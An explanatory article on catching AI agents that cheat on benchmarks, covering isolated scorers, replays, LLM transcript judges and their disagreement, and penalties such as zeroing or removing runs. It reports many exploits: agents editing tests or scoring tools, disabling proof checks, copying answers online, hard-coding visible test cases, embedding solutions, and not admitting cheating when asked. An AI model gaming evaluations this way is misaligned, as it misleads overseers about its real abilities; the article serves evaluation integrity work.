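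OWE-Bench provides some evidence that separating the scorer from the agent helps prevent exploits. Its scorer runs offline on another machine, takes only specified files from the agent and uses its own clean copy of the checking code. During the benchmark's main evaluation, one model edited the tool that collects submitted changes, and GPT-6.1 Sol tried to guess the secret seeds by brute force. Cole and colleagues found that no attempt to tamper with the scorer raised a score.

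### What isolation misses

A separate scorer doesn't help if the exploit is inside the work the agent submits. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem-proving task where the scorer independently rebuilt the agent's proof from scratch. The submitted file contained a setting that turned off the check the scorer relied on, so a false proof got full marks. An arena has the same weakness if its engine reads settings from a file in the bot's folder.

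In one task, an agent had to work out which records in a telecom dataset belonged together. It found the answers in the benchmark's public repository, put them in the required format and passed all ten tests. Nothing in the submitted file distinguishes copied answers from real work. Likewise, match results don't show whether an agent wrote its bot or downloaded last year's winner. Blocking internet access prevents this kind of copying, but then agents can't look up documentation or install software packages. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but allows access to approved websites and software installation in cybersecurity tests.

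Zheng and colleagues compared six common ways of isolating agents. Running the scorer separately prevented most tampering with files and results. None of the six helped when an error counted as success or when the scoring rule failed to capture the real task. A designer can fix the first problem by requiring any match without a valid result to be replayed.

### Replays and fresh opponents

The check that takes the least compute after a match is to replay the recorded moves in a clean copy of the match engine and compare the results, since the bots don't need to run again. A replay shows whether somebody altered the result or the board during the match. It won't find a bug in how the engine implements the rules, because the clean copy has the same bug. An engine written independently from the same rules would catch many of those bugs.

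A replay also won't reveal a bot that predicts the random numbers, since all its moves are legal. To catch such a bot, designers can add opponents whose results they know in advance, such as a truly random player in rock-paper-scissors. A bot that cheats to win by 30 points is hard to spot from a single 1,000-turn match, but over 100 matches chance moves the average by only about 2.6 points, so luck couldn't explain an average win of 30.

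New opponents can also expose programs that use shortcuts for the opponents or test cases their author knew about. In seven OWE-Bench runs, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special code for functions in the practice programs, and all seven runs failed the hidden checks.

A lower score against new opponents doesn't prove cheating. In OWE-Bench, models scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on visible ones, and very few runs contained an attempt to cheat. Argon's gap was 35 points, and scoring only the visible cases would have raised it from eighth place to fifth. New opponents also don't prevent or reveal an exploit of the match engine, which works equally well against any opponent.

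### Reading the records

Finding out how an agent got its score requires reading the transcript of its commands and the replies. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used three language models to read each one together with the intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each model rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating.

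Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the share of all runs that succeeded through cheating:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code for particular tests | 0.2% |
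| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashed the server without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers could have missed cases. Several models used the same loopholes in a few CVE-Bench tasks, so fixing those tasks would probably have removed much of the 4.8%.

Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. CAISI found that all 14 models it examined on Cybench had tried to guess an answer at least once, without success. Guessing is at most a mild form of cheating. Some models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't work because the scorer restored them.

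The models CAISI tested date from 2025 or earlier. The UK's AISI tested five newer models, and all of them tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This figure can't be compared with CAISI's percentages because AISI counts failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Reviewers have to judge whether an agent cheated by looking at what it did, because asking the agent isn't enough. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues judged agents by their actions, counting a run as cheating only if the agent's commands showed that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended work.

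Language models read all 2,912 OWE-Bench runs, and people checked every case that was counted. The audit found attempts to exploit the score in 38 runs (1.3%), only eight of which had earned any points. Cole and colleagues set those eight scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no ranks. They left out 11 borderline cases but published them with the audit data.

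Human checking removes false accusations, but it doesn't find cases that the language models missed. Even if reviewers caught every case, a small number of runs couldn't rule out rare cheating. The audit found no attempts in DeepSeek's 208 runs, but an agent that cheats in 1.4% of runs would have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of 208.

### When model judges disagree

Incident-Arena shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The judge, a language model, gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant questionable behavior, such as looking for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more meant a deliberate strategy to pass the checks without a proper repair, which counted as a successful exploit if the run also passed. Fu and colleagues gave the same 3,000 runs to four judges. The percentages in the table cover the 2,272 runs that all four scored.

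| Judge | Scored 0.3 or more | Scored 0.85 or more | Refused to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 138 runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% | 696 runs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% | 0 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% | 11 runs |

With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, cheating looks fairly uncommon. With GPT-6 Astra, most runs look suspicious. The two put only 44.4% of runs in the same category, and they would have agreed on about 36.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

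κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.444 − 0.367) / (1 − 0.367) ≈ 0.12,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The most consistent pair, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini, reached 0.67.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra put only 51% of runs in the same category but ranked the runs in a similar order (correlation 0.85), so much of their disagreement is about where one category ends and the next begins. Designers could therefore set a separate threshold for each judge, using runs that people have already labeled. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that without such labels, nobody can tell which judge is more accurate.

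Refusals are also a problem because a judge may be most likely to refuse transcripts that look like hacking, which matter most. Designers should count a refusal as a run that still needs checking.

Judges also make mistakes because transcripts omit information, such as which files the scorer actually read. Zheng and colleagues found that a judge that saw only transcripts was right 36% of the time, while a method that also used records from the benchmark's own machines was right 96% of the time. Keeping those records means adding monitoring to the benchmark before it runs, which is more work than saving transcripts.

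Even a fairly accurate judge will flag many honest runs if cheating is rare. Suppose 1.3% of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest runs. It flags 117 runs correctly and about 494 wrongly, so about four out of five flags are wrong. A judge like this is useful for choosing which transcripts people should read but shouldn't change scores by itself. People also need to read a random sample of the runs it cleared, since that is the only way to estimate how many cheating runs it misses.

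### Voiding, zeroing or rerunning

After confirming an exploit, designers must decide what happens to the score. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, has different penalties for cheating by the model and cheating by the submitter. Under its *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, a run scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, for example by finding the solution online. If the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent task-specific information, the entire submission is removed.

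Entrants must provide a transcript of every successful run, and an AI judge checks them all. Entrants can challenge its findings. Terminal-Bench plans to publish the judge so that people can check their runs before submitting them. This is fair to honest entrants, but it lets dishonest ones revise their agents until the judge no longer flags their runs. The update doesn't give the judge's error rate.

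The cases so far show why a single penalty wouldn't work well:

- OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, ran with altered time limits. The company said it hadn't known this was cheating. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the agent was rerun with the correct limits and came first again.
- OB-1 also turned out to have encrypted solutions stored inside it. Terminal-Bench removed it, and OpenBlock apologized publicly.
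- QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the test files for each task, which the company called an accident. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet in several runs, and Terminal-Bench changed those scores to zero.

The choice of penalty can affect a score more than the agent's ability does. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long humans take on tasks that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable.

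Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs can overestimate it, as with the win rates in the text games with planted flaws. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, and its estimate of 71 hours had a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. The best solution is usually to close the loophole and rerun the task, though this costs more and gives the model another attempt.

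In a contest between bots, penalizing a bot for an exploit also affects its opponents. Suppose bot A exploits the match engine in every match. Turning all A's wins into losses gives a free win only to the bots that happened to face A. If A is disqualified, it is fairer for the designers to delete all its matches and recalculate the ranking from the rest. If A stays in the contest, they should repair the engine and replay A's matches.
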